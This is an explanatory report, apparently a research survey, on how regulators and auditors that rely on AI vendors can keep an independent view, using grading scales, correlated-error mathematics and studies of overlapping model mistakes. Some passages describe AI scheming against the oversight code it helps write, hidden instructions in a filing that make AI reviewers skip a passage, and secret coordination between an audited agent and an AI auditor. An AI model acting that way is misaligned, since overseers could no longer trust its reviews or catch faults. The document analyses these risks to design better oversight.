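# How oversight bodies that use AI can stay independent: designs and the evidence for them

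## What independence means for an oversight body that uses AI

An oversight body is an institution that checks others. A financial regulator checks banks, a court reviews the decisions of government agencies, a public auditor examines how departments spend money, and a newsroom reports on all of them. These bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to read documents, search records and pick out cases for closer attention, and some buy it from companies they also scrutinise. Independence has traditionally meant distance from the people under scrutiny, who should not appoint the body's head or set its budget. AI also raises the question of whether a body can still find things out for itself when it relies on someone else's software for much of its reading.

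A check is useful because it adds information that the checked party did not choose to give. A regulator that knows only what a firm has told it can confirm little more than that the firm's account is consistent. Most regulators start close to that position. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes present oversight as mainly retrospective and dependent on information and analysis from the regulated party, with a real risk that review becomes a formality. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of where this can lead. The regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. The regulator had a legal mandate and public money but lacked an independent vantage point, which here means the ability to learn facts and reach judgments that the overseen party, its suppliers or its AI systems have not shaped.

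AI can widen what an oversight body sees as well as narrow it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes the hopeful case that courts and the US Congress could ask an AI system about an agency's decision and cheaply get enough expertise to judge at least some of its substance, where they now judge mostly procedure. An oversight body that refuses AI altogether may see less than the organisations it checks.

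### How ordinary the use of AI has become

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators: Ofcom (communications), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, data protection), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, financial firms) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, competition and consumer law). In June 2026 the DRCF (2026) summarised a year of sessions in which the four compared their work with generative AI, which produces text or other content on request. All four had rolled out AI productivity tools to staff. The CMA was also using the technology in enforcement. It built AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to go through websites as a customer would and record what happens. The agents look for practices such as drip pricing, where sellers add compulsory fees to a low headline price before checkout. As a result,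 the CMA opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred more.

The FCA's pilot had more mixed results. Its language models posed as consumers and looked for "sludge", such as friction that makes a subscription hard to cancel. They completed many audits quickly, but they read webpages imperfectly and gave consistent output only after their instructions were carefully refined. People still had to verify the models' findings. The FCA has since announced that it plans to become an "agentic regulator", according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI*. All of this is the regulators' own account of their projects. The DRCF published no error rates for the CMA's agents and did not name the companies whose models its members use.

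*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives an older and more cautious picture of AI use at seven federal financial regulators, as of December 2024. The National Credit Union Administration used AI to predict the figures in credit unions' quarterly reports and queried those that fell outside the predicted range. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission used it to look for insider trading, and experts then reviewed the flagged trades. Federal Reserve examiners used it to search collections of bank documents, mostly of 100 to over 1,000 items, that they had previously gone through by hand. None of the seven used generative AI for supervision at the time, though some were considering it, so the findings probably understate current use.

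Every regulator in GAO's review that used AI told GAO that it never relied on the output as its sole source of information. Although this practice lets examiners weigh the results of an AI search against other information, it doesn't help them weigh a document that the search failed to return.

Public auditors have used AI to see more than they otherwise could. The INTOSAI Journal's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* describes an environmental audit in which auditors could not reach the plantation sites, so they used AI models to estimate tree height, species and canopy density from satellite images. Auditors also used AI to search procurement data for signs of collusion, such as rival bidders with the same internet address. The satellite example is more instructive because the images did not depend on the audited body's own description of its trees.

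Access to AI tools is still more common than regular use. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), a guide for regulators, cites a 2025 census that found 12% of the country's public servants used AI daily or weekly and 67% had never tried it for work. Those figures cover the whole public service, so regulators may differ.

### A regulator that buys from a company it checks

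The ICO, for example, both regulates Microsoft and uses its AI. Its staff use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that runs on large language models, to summarise emails and documents, analyse responses to public consultations and draft text, according to the ICO's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. About 15% of staff used it during an earlier trial, according to the ICO's *Microsoft 365 Copilot (pilot phase)*. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), the ICO credited its own engagement for changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta.

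In October the ICO published the results of its supervision of companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other tools run. *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026), a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that ten developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had changed their data protection practices or promised to. The published results therefore show no sign that the ICO went easy on its supplier, but they would not include problems its staff never noticed, which are harder to check for.

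As a simplified example, suppose a regulator with 200 staff reviews 10,000 filings a year. Its reviewers use an AI model to summarise each filing, compare it with earlier ones and suggest which deserve a closer look. Some of the filings come from the company that made the model. One of these mentions a serious incident in a single line on page 60, and the summary leaves it out. The reviewer, who has a queue waiting, closes the file. A person made the decision and the regulator remains accountable for it, but the decision was based on facts selected by the company's own product. The Ministry for Regulation warns of this weakness in human review, known as automation bias, in which people grow used to AI output and begin to accept it without enough scrutiny.

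### Three sources of pressure

The line is most likely missing because of an ordinary mistake. Three other possible causes matter more for independence, because each would push the error in a particular direction.

**The vendor's commercial interest.** A vendor, meaning a company that supplies an AI model or the platform it runs on, could tune its model to treat the vendor's own filings leniently. A regulator's dependence on the product also creates pressure. Once 200 people have organised their work around it, the vendor can raise the price or change the terms, and a regulator that would find it hard to leave has a reason to avoid a dispute. The Ministry for Regulation therefore advises regulators to write audit rights, exit plans and price protection into their contracts, and it cautions that vendors fill the gap where a regulator's own judgement is weak. Routine testing may not expose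 favouritism. The evaluation methods that the DRCF describes compare a model's answers with reference answers for accuracy, style and substance. A model could pass these tests and still favour its vendor, unless the test set included the vendor's documents.

**A government may be able to pressure the vendor.** Every vendor operates under some state's laws, and many want that state's contracts. A government could press a vendor to change how its model handles a subject, hand over what reviewers have typed into it, or end the service. Courts and public auditors are especially vulnerable because they check the government. So is a regulator that buys its model from abroad. The New Zealand guidance tells regulators to confirm where a vendor holds their data and who can access it. That is sensible, but a clause about storage does not stop a government from pressing the vendor to change the model's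 answers.

**AI systems may acquire goals that nobody chose**, because developers train them on data and do not write their behaviour line by line. Researchers call it scheming when a model pursues such goals covertly. Google DeepMind has argued in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, that its models are not capable of scheming. One objection in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns AI that helps to write the code, monitors and logs later used to oversee AI, because a misbehaving system could then attack the oversight itself. The invented regulator would face this risk if it asked its model to help build the software that selects which filings a person reads.

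*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about software testing. When models certify models in a closed loop, the check loses the independence that made it informative. Existing standards, which look at how an organisation separates its teams, cannot detect the loss. The paper argues that much of the independence can be recovered if the checkers differ in kind, especially if some follow fixed rules that give the same answer every time, provided that someone measures how independent the checkers are. Both works present arguments about how oversight could fail, and neither reports a case in which an AI system deceived a regulator.

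The remedy depends on the source of the pressure. A good contract constrains a company, but it gives much less protection against a government that can override it and none against a model's unintended aims.

### Principal, substrate and evidence independence

Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes grading it from 0 to 3 on three separate scales.

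*Principal independence* is how separate the checked party is from whoever controls and pays the checker. A team that reviews its own work gets the lowest grade. A second team in the same reporting line ranks slightly higher, and a separate firm that the checked party hires and pays ranks higher again. The top grade requires a third party to appoint and pay a checker that has enforceable access rights. *Who Can Say No?* uses a blunter test based on who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

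*Substrate independence* is the degree to which the checker and the checked party share no AI model, tools or hosting that could fail together. If both rely on the same model, they are likely to miss the same faults for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Sharing the same model version, tools and hosting earns no credit. A different version of the model earns a little, and a different vendor with different tools earns more. The top grade requires that the two sides share no trained component and that fixed rules anyone can rerun settle the essential checks. A person who redoes a check by hand also shares none of the AI's components, though people and machines may still get the same hard cases wrong. If a vendor will not disclose what its product runs on, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade at 1.

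*Evidence independence* is how well the records a checker relies on are protected from alteration by the checked party or its suppliers. A system's own account of what it did ranks lowest, and logs that the AI provider controls rank just above it. Digitally signed records held by an outside witness rank higher because later tampering can be detected. Records from protected hardware that can prove which software produced them rank highest.

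Even an unaltered record may cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checked its own register of 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because their readings might have been incomplete. For 74 of those, the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. They therefore ask that each important record state what it covers and what it leaves out.

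The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness to exploit. The paper acknowledges that this assumes a 2 on one scale is comparable to a 2 on another, which is a choice made in designing the scales and can't be proved. It uses the term "well-attested irrelevance" for the result of an independent but badly designed audit, since a high grade does not mean that the checker asked the right questions.

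The invented regulator gets an overall grade of 0. It has public funding and a legal mandate, so its principal independence is 3. But its substrate independence is 0, because its reviewers use the company's model to read filings that the company may well have drafted with the same model. Its evidence independence is also 0, because the filings are the company's own account of itself. Using a rival's model would raise the substrate grade but not the overall grade, because the facts would still come from the company.

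### Seven designs

Proposals for keeping an AI-using body independent fall into seven designs, and most bodies could combine several of them.

| Design | What the body does | Pressure it is mainly meant to counter |
|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | Uses models from different companies, sometimes on the same case | Vendor's commercial interest; unintended aims, if the models really differ |
| Open-weight models run in-house | Downloads a model's trained parameters and runs it on machines it controls | Vendor's commercial interest; government pressure on the vendor |
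| Review without AI | Has people handle a share of cases from start to finish, and practises working when the tools are down | Unintended aims; loss of service under vendor or government pressure |
| Conflict rules for purchasing | Limits what it may buy from companies it oversees, and on what terms | Vendor's commercial interest |
| Publicly funded models | Uses models or computing that public institutions pay for and govern | Vendor's commercial interest |
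| Red-team units | Has its own staff attack its tools and slip test cases with known faults into ordinary work | Unintended aims; hidden favouritism towards the vendor |
| Disclosure | Records and publishes which AI it used, and for what | Vendor's commercial interest; the other two, if outsiders examine the records |

Some of these designs replace one source of pressure with another. A publicly funded model frees the regulator from relying on a company but may tie it more closely to the government that funds the model. Three vendors in one country give the regulator a choice of supplier, but the same government can pressure all three. None of the seven designs alone gives the regulator records that the AI company could not have altered. For that, it needs inspection powers or logs witnessed by an outsider, whatever model its reviewers use.

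## Theory: how shared components limit a second check

The invented regulator could try to catch more faults by running another AI model, or ten more, over each of its 10,000 filings. Each extra model helps less the more often it misses the same faults as the others. Engineers who build backup systems for reactors and factories have studied this problem for half a century, and Ghanem and Al-Bander use their mathematics to quantify the three grades of independence.

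### The weakest-link rule

Grades for principal independence depend on incentives, grades for substrate independence on shared components, and grades for evidence independence on who could tamper with a record unnoticed. Unlike the grade below it, the top evidence grade uses protected hardware that also exposes a provider that invents an entry before anyone signs it. None of the evidence grades exposes a flaw in the hardware itself.

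An audit with grades P, S and E gets the overall grade

$$g=\min(P,S,E).$$

The rule assumes an adversary who can choose where to attack. A checker under the adversary's control will approve anything, a checker that runs the same model as the checked party will miss the same errors, and altered records can support any conclusion. Averaging the grades would hide these weaknesses, since the hypothetical regulator, with grades of 3, 0 and 0, would score 1.

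This reasoning applies better to deliberate deception than to ordinary error. The summary probably left out the incident on page 60 by mistake, and mistakes are not aimed at the weakest scale. A regulator concerned with mistakes wants to know how many an audit will find on average, and Ghanem and Al-Bander advise against using the overall grade to estimate that.

### How often two checkers miss the same fault

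Suppose the company's own check misses a serious fault with probability $p_A$ and the regulator's check misses it with probability $p_B$. If the two checks are independent, both miss it with probability $p_Ap_B$. Usually, though, a fault that gets past one check is more likely to get past the other. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much more likely. It equals the excess of the joint miss rate over $p_Ap_B$, divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rearranging gives

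$$\Pr[\text{both miss}] = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

Suppose 1,000 filings each contain a serious fault, and two checks each miss 10% of these faults. The number of faults that get past both checks is 10 if $\rho$ is 0, about 50 if $\rho$ is 0.44, and 100 if $\rho$ is 1. When $\rho$ is 1, the second check catches none of the faults that the first missed.

The same correlation shows how many independent reviewers a larger panel is worth. Score each of $n$ reviewers 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, then average the scores. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. Each reviewer contributes a variance of $p(1-p)$ to the total, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contributes a covariance of $\rho p(1-p)$. Dividing the sum by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

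$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

A panel of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent reviewers would have a variance of $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine reviewers at $\rho=0.44$ therefore count as $9/4.52$, or about two. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two reviewers. The formula implies a correlation of 0.44 for the panel in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine models from seven developers were worth roughly two independent votes. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower average correlation, 0.206, and were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

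The formula describes how much a panel's average score varies, not the chance that every member misses a fault. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives an exact ratio for raw error rates only when the reviewers' errors have equal variance, so a panel that mixes strong and weak reviewers breaks the assumption. A regulator estimating $\rho$ for its own tools should also calculate it separately for faulty and sound filings. Using repeated judgments by one model, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that pooling right and wrong items makes a model's accuracy look like correlated error, because an accurate model gives different answers on the two groups.

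### The floor that extra reviewers cannot pass

A correlation records that two reviewers fail together without explaining why. Ghanem and Al-Bander supply a cause. Each component that the two sides share, such as the model, its safety filters or the software that fetches documents, has some chance of making both miss a given fault. Call that chance $\gamma_c$ for component $c$, and call the set of shared components $D$. The two sides escape a shared failure only if every component in $D$ works, so the chance of at least one shared failure is

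$$\gamma_D = 1-\prod_{c\in D}(1-\gamma_c).$$

If a shared model causes a joint miss 3% of the time and a shared document reader does so 1% of the time, $\gamma_D$ is $1-0.97\times0.99$, or about 4%. When no shared failure occurs, each reviewer still misses the fault independently with probability $q$. A single reviewer's total miss rate and the correlation between any two are then

$$p=\gamma_D+(1-\gamma_D)q, \qquad \rho=\frac{\gamma_D(1-q)}{\gamma_D+(1-\gamma_D)q}.$$

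Now let $k$ reviewers look at the same fault, counting the company's own check as one of them. The fault gets past everyone if a shared failure occurs, or if none occurs and all $k$ miss it separately:

$$\Pr[\text{all miss}]=\gamma_D+(1-\gamma_D)q^k.$$

The second term shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, but the first stays constant. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, $\gamma_D$ is about 4.6%. Two reviewers jointly miss 4.9% of faults, three miss 4.65% and nine miss 4.64%. Two independent reviewers would miss 1%, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that one reviewer on a separate substrate can be worth more than any number on a shared one.

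The 4.6% floor comes from a panel of models from different developers, so changing vendor does not necessarily remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a floor of 9% for reviewers that run the checked party's own model. At the lower correlation of 0.206, the same formulas give a floor of about 2.2%.

All these floors may be too high. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, observed that the average miss rate and the correlation between pairs of reviewers do not determine the floor. If faults vary in difficulty but none is impossible to spot, the average miss rate can still be 10% and the correlation the same, yet nine reviewers jointly miss only 0.94% of faults, and adding more reviewers keeps lowering that figure. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point and now treat 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with the data, though the true floor could be zero.

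Which account is closer to the truth probably depends on the fault. If a company hides text in a filing that tells an AI model to ignore a passage, and the trick works on a whole family of models, every reviewer from that family will miss that passage. A badly worded disclosure is more likely to be just hard to spot, so a tenth reader might notice what nine missed. Tests on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish the two cases. Tests on panels of three can begin to, since the joint miss rate would be 4.65% with the full floor and 3.20% with none. But a 1% floor would give 3.33%, which would be hard to distinguish from no floor.

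Toeda also questioned the 1% benchmark, because even a well-separated reviewer shares something with the first one. Under the paper's assumptions, adding a second reviewer from another vendor leaves 4.91% of faults undetected, and adding one with the top substrate grade leaves 1.41%.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers call the ratio $\beta=\gamma_D/p$ the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a cause in common with its backup. In the example above it is $0.046/0.10$, so 46% of a reviewer's misses would be shared. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, the expected share is roughly 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics of diverse design. If the comparison holds, different brands of AI model provide much weaker backup than engineers expect from different designs of controller.

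Engineers estimate the factor under that standard by answering 37 scored questions about eight kinds of defence against common causes (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*). Nobody has an equivalent for AI reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that no one can yet estimate the failure rates of individual shared components. They also assume that those components fail independently, so they would overstate $\gamma_D$ if two failed through the same mechanism.

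Software made common-cause failures harder to guard against before AI did. In reactor safety systems, hardware failures with a common cause often happen at different times, which gives operators a chance to respond. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, warned that identical software in identical backup systems could fail everywhere at once. Writing the software separately helps less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which supports the idea that some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle.

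### Audits compared under the model

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an imaginary AI agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags mismatches. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent drop a flag, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an employee who rewrites the agent's log afterwards, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. For each fault the agent missed, they multiply three quantities to get the chance that the audit catches and reports it.

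- The chance that someone reports a fault after the audit finds it depends on the principal grade. They set it at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 for grades 0 to 3.
- The chance that a second AI reviewer finds the fault depends on the substrate grade. They set the beta factor at 0.90, 0.70, 0.46 and 0.05, which gives 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9%.
- The last quantity is 1 if the records could reveal the fault and 0 if they could not. The first two faults need only the provider's log, while the rewritten log and the secret coordination need records that show tampering.

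They differ from the second quantity in two places. At substrate grade 3, a fixed-rule check always finds the duplicate invoice, and records that show tampering always reveal the rewritten log.

| Audit (grades P, S, E) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs (1, 0, 1) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
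| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records (2, 0, 2) | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate substrate, attested records (1, 3, 3) | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, separate substrate, attested records (2, 3, 3) | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator-appointed, separate substrate, provider's logs (3, 3, 1) | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Regulator-appointed, separate substrate, attested records (3, 3, 3) | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

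An internal audit that uses the same model family finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it can see (0.6 × 9.9%). Replacing the internal team with an outside firm and adding tamper-evident records raises that to only 8.9% if the firm uses the same model family. An outside firm with a separate substrate and attested records, which come from protected hardware, finds and reports 77.3% of even the faults it is least likely to catch.

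The fifth row is the most relevant to oversight bodies. A regulator can have a strong mandate and its own AI and still catch nothing when the log is false. Starting from grades of 1 on all three scales, raising only the principal or only the substrate grade to 3 does not improve the worst case, but raising only the evidence grade improves it by 17.4 percentage points. Under this model, a regulator that already relies on provider logs should spend money on better records before it buys a second AI model.

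Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the numbers behind these results, and nobody has measured them for any real audit. When they varied the two assumptions behind the 5.9%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% depends on the assumption that the top substrate grade greatly reduces shared misses even for faults that fixed rules cannot check, and it falls to 45.8% without that assumption. The zeros depend on a different assumption, that an auditor who has only an alterable log cannot discover the alteration. A real auditor might discover it by asking the supplier for its copy of the invoice.

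### Do the grades mean the same thing on each scale?

The weakest-link rule compares grades from three different scales, and the model's results cast doubt on whether the scales match. For example, an audit with grades of 1, 2 and 3 has its lowest grade on principal independence, where the model assumes a 60% chance of reporting. But its substrate grade of 2 corresponds to only a 50.9% chance of finding the fault, so in the model the substrate is the weaker link despite its higher grade. Splitting one level of the substrate scale into two would also move some audits up or down without any change in how they worked.

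As a result, the overall grade can rank audits in the wrong order. An internal team with a separate substrate and attested records has an overall grade of 1 and catches at least 51.6% of missed faults. An audit graded 2 on every scale, which Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest as a minimum for high-risk systems, catches at least 45.8%. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the worst-case share of missed faults caught ranges from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat their suggested minimums as placeholders and ask auditors to publish all three grades.

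The paper also compared the lowest grade with other ways of combining the three grades, across all 64 possible combinations. After the results were put on a common range, the average overstated worst-case protection in 92% of cases and the lowest grade did so in 27%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in 16% but understated it more often. The lowest grade's advantage over the average depends partly on giving self-review no credit. When self-reviewers were assumed to report 20% of what they find, the average ranked worst-case protection better than the lowest grade did.

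So the case for the weakest-link rule depends mainly on the argument about an adversary who can choose where to attack. The rule is still a useful warning against adding strength on one scale while ignoring another, but it is a poor basis for a legal threshold.

### People, coverage, pressure and skill

The model accounts for human reviewers only in a limited way. Redoing a check by hand can earn the top substrate grade, but the comparison of audits includes people only as reporters of what the AI reviewer finds. It leaves out faults the internal team's staff would notice themselves, so the 5.9% does not apply to a department that also tests invoices by hand. It also deducts nothing for automation bias.

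People also tend to miss the same hard cases. From data in which 100 people had labelled each item, Kohli estimated that ten human reviewers are equivalent to about four to six independent ones. That is better than the AI panel, but a second human check is still not fully independent. The model assumes that misses become unrelated once two reviewers share no components, so it overstates the independence of both human and AI reviewers.

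Ghanem and Al-Bander keep coverage out of the three evidence grades and ask auditors to report it separately, because a record can be authentic but incomplete, or complete but forged. Shortcuts can fail here too. At the company whose register of public addresses they cite, 294 of the 298 pages whose content had changed between readings were the same length as before, so a check that compared only length would have missed nearly all the changes.

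The model also leaves out false alarms, so an AI reviewer that flagged every filing would score perfectly. Suppose 1,000 filings pass a first check and 10 of them are faulty. If a second check misses the same 10 and wrongly holds back 100 sound filings, 10 of the remaining 900 are faulty, and the share of passed filings that are faulty rises from 1% to 1.1%. The regulator has also paid for 100 needless reviews.

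**The equations have no term for political pressure.** The principal scale covers who appoints and pays the checker, but a minister can also threaten next year's budget or pressure the company that supplies the checker's model. The substrate grade also doesn't account for a vendor's country. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the parties do not collude outside the channels their grades cover and that vendors describe their products truthfully. These assumptions exclude much of the problem for a court or public auditor that checks its own government.

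The model gives every AI reviewer the same miss rate, but in practice an oversight body may have to choose between a strong AI model that shares components with the company's and a weaker reviewer that shares none. The formula for two checkers gives a rough comparison. If the company's own check misses 10% of faults, a fully independent reviewer that misses 40% leaves 4% undetected, which is below the 4.6% floor for an unlimited panel of correlated reviewers. If that floor does not exist, nine correlated reviewers would do better than the weaker one, leaving 0.94% undetected.

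## Experiments: does a second vendor's model catch different errors?

A second model is worth buying only if it catches problems the first one misses. A rival vendor has no reason to protect the company whose model left the page 60 incident out of its summary, so using a second vendor addresses the worry about favouritism. Whether the second model also catches unintentional mistakes depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Researchers measured this kind of overlap for ordinary computer programs in the 1980s and have recently begun to measure it for language models.

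### Programs written separately

By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls and railway signals around Gothenburg ran on pairs of separately written programs, on the theory that two such programs would rarely fail in the same way. Knight and Leveson tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without consulting each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

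Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the published rates would have produced about 126. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and all the shared faults that the researchers had analysed occurred in programs from both universities. For instance, some students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

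Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, mostly on students with little professional experience. They concluded that the benefit of a second version may be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that second versions are useless. Their result also undercut a proposal to skip manual checks wherever two programs agreed. The invented regulator would be tempted to do the same with two AI models.

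Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in place of students. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case screen. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common cause was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Using different tools did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool.

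Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues had every possible trio of programs vote, cutting average failures from 387 per program to 131 per trio. Nearly all of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, but at the 95th percentile voting cut failures only from 429 to 419.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

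*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford collection of test results covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the rate was 42% for 349 models and 12,032 questions, compared with 13% by chance.

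Sharing a vendor explained little of this. Once the researchers allowed for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often on Helm than two from different companies. On the Hugging Face questions, where they also allowed for features such as architecture, the difference was about 7 points. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A regulator that contracts with two vendors could therefore get two models that are effectively the same.

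Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to a regulator's work. For an average pair of models from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' errors correlate, because any quirk in a human rating counts as an error shared by every model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. So in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted.

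### Judges that favour similar models

An oversight body will often ask a model to assess someone else's text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark, without an answer key, the free-text answers that 39 models had given to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The same models also answered the questions as multiple choice, so the researchers could measure each one's accuracy and how far its answers matched the judge's beyond chance.

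The nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (the remaining correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the exam and Llama 51%. If a company drafts its filings with its own model, a similar model from a rival might therefore grade them leniently, even if nobody intended it. This is an extrapolation, because the study used exam answers and showed a correlation, not a cause.

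The panel that Kohli found to be worth about two independent votes had the narrower task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in one test which of two explanations fits better. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of three collections in which 100 people had labelled every item, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. In the main collection, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from two different companies, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap more.

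Some of those "errors" are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity does not explain everything, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The benefit of using models from different vendors varies a lot by task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used model judges to check product data for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel beat every individual judge. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, whereas Kohli measured 0.60 between versions of the same two models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average.

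*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) reports that fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, while a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 0.11%. The gap remained when the pool included only one model per provider. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these shared errors, but the result suggests that testing models in pairs underestimates how often they all fail on the same question.

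### Why the errors overlap, and whether overlap grows

Developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant. Some also train one model on another's output (distillation). Any of these practices could teach models from different vendors the same mistakes, but nobody has separated their effects. Goel and colleagues found that errors overlapped more among models trained to follow instructions, and only slightly more on harder questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested one training method that rewards preferred answers and found that it slightly reduced the correlation between small models' errors, though it used only three base models and a short training run. Distillation is especially hard for a buyer to detect, because different vendors' products can derive from the same model.

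Overlap in errors appears to grow with capability. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and found that models in the higher bands made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the most recent study, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models that were right 66% of the time.

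Although strong models' errors overlap more, two strong models can still miss less in total than two weak ones. By the formula for two checks, two of those leading models would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, and two of the small ones on about 16%. This advantage disappeared on a second dataset, about the safety of responses, where the leading models' accuracy fell to 71%. There the formula gives 21% for two leading models and 19% for two small ones.

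### From test questions to filings

Most of these studies gave a model a short question and a fixed list of answers. Filings are long, and the most serious mistake a model can make with one is to leave something out. Two models choosing among four options will sometimes pick the same wrong answer by chance, which can't happen in the same way when each writes its own summary. But long documents may create shared weaknesses that short questions don't reveal, such as skimming an appendix. The correlations above are therefore poor estimates for filings, where the true correlation could be higher or lower.

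Test questions also contain many errors to study, while serious faults in filings may be rare. These experiments measured honest mistakes, and none tested whether a model favors documents from its own maker, which is the regulator's main reason to use a rival's model.

### Rules for combining two vendors

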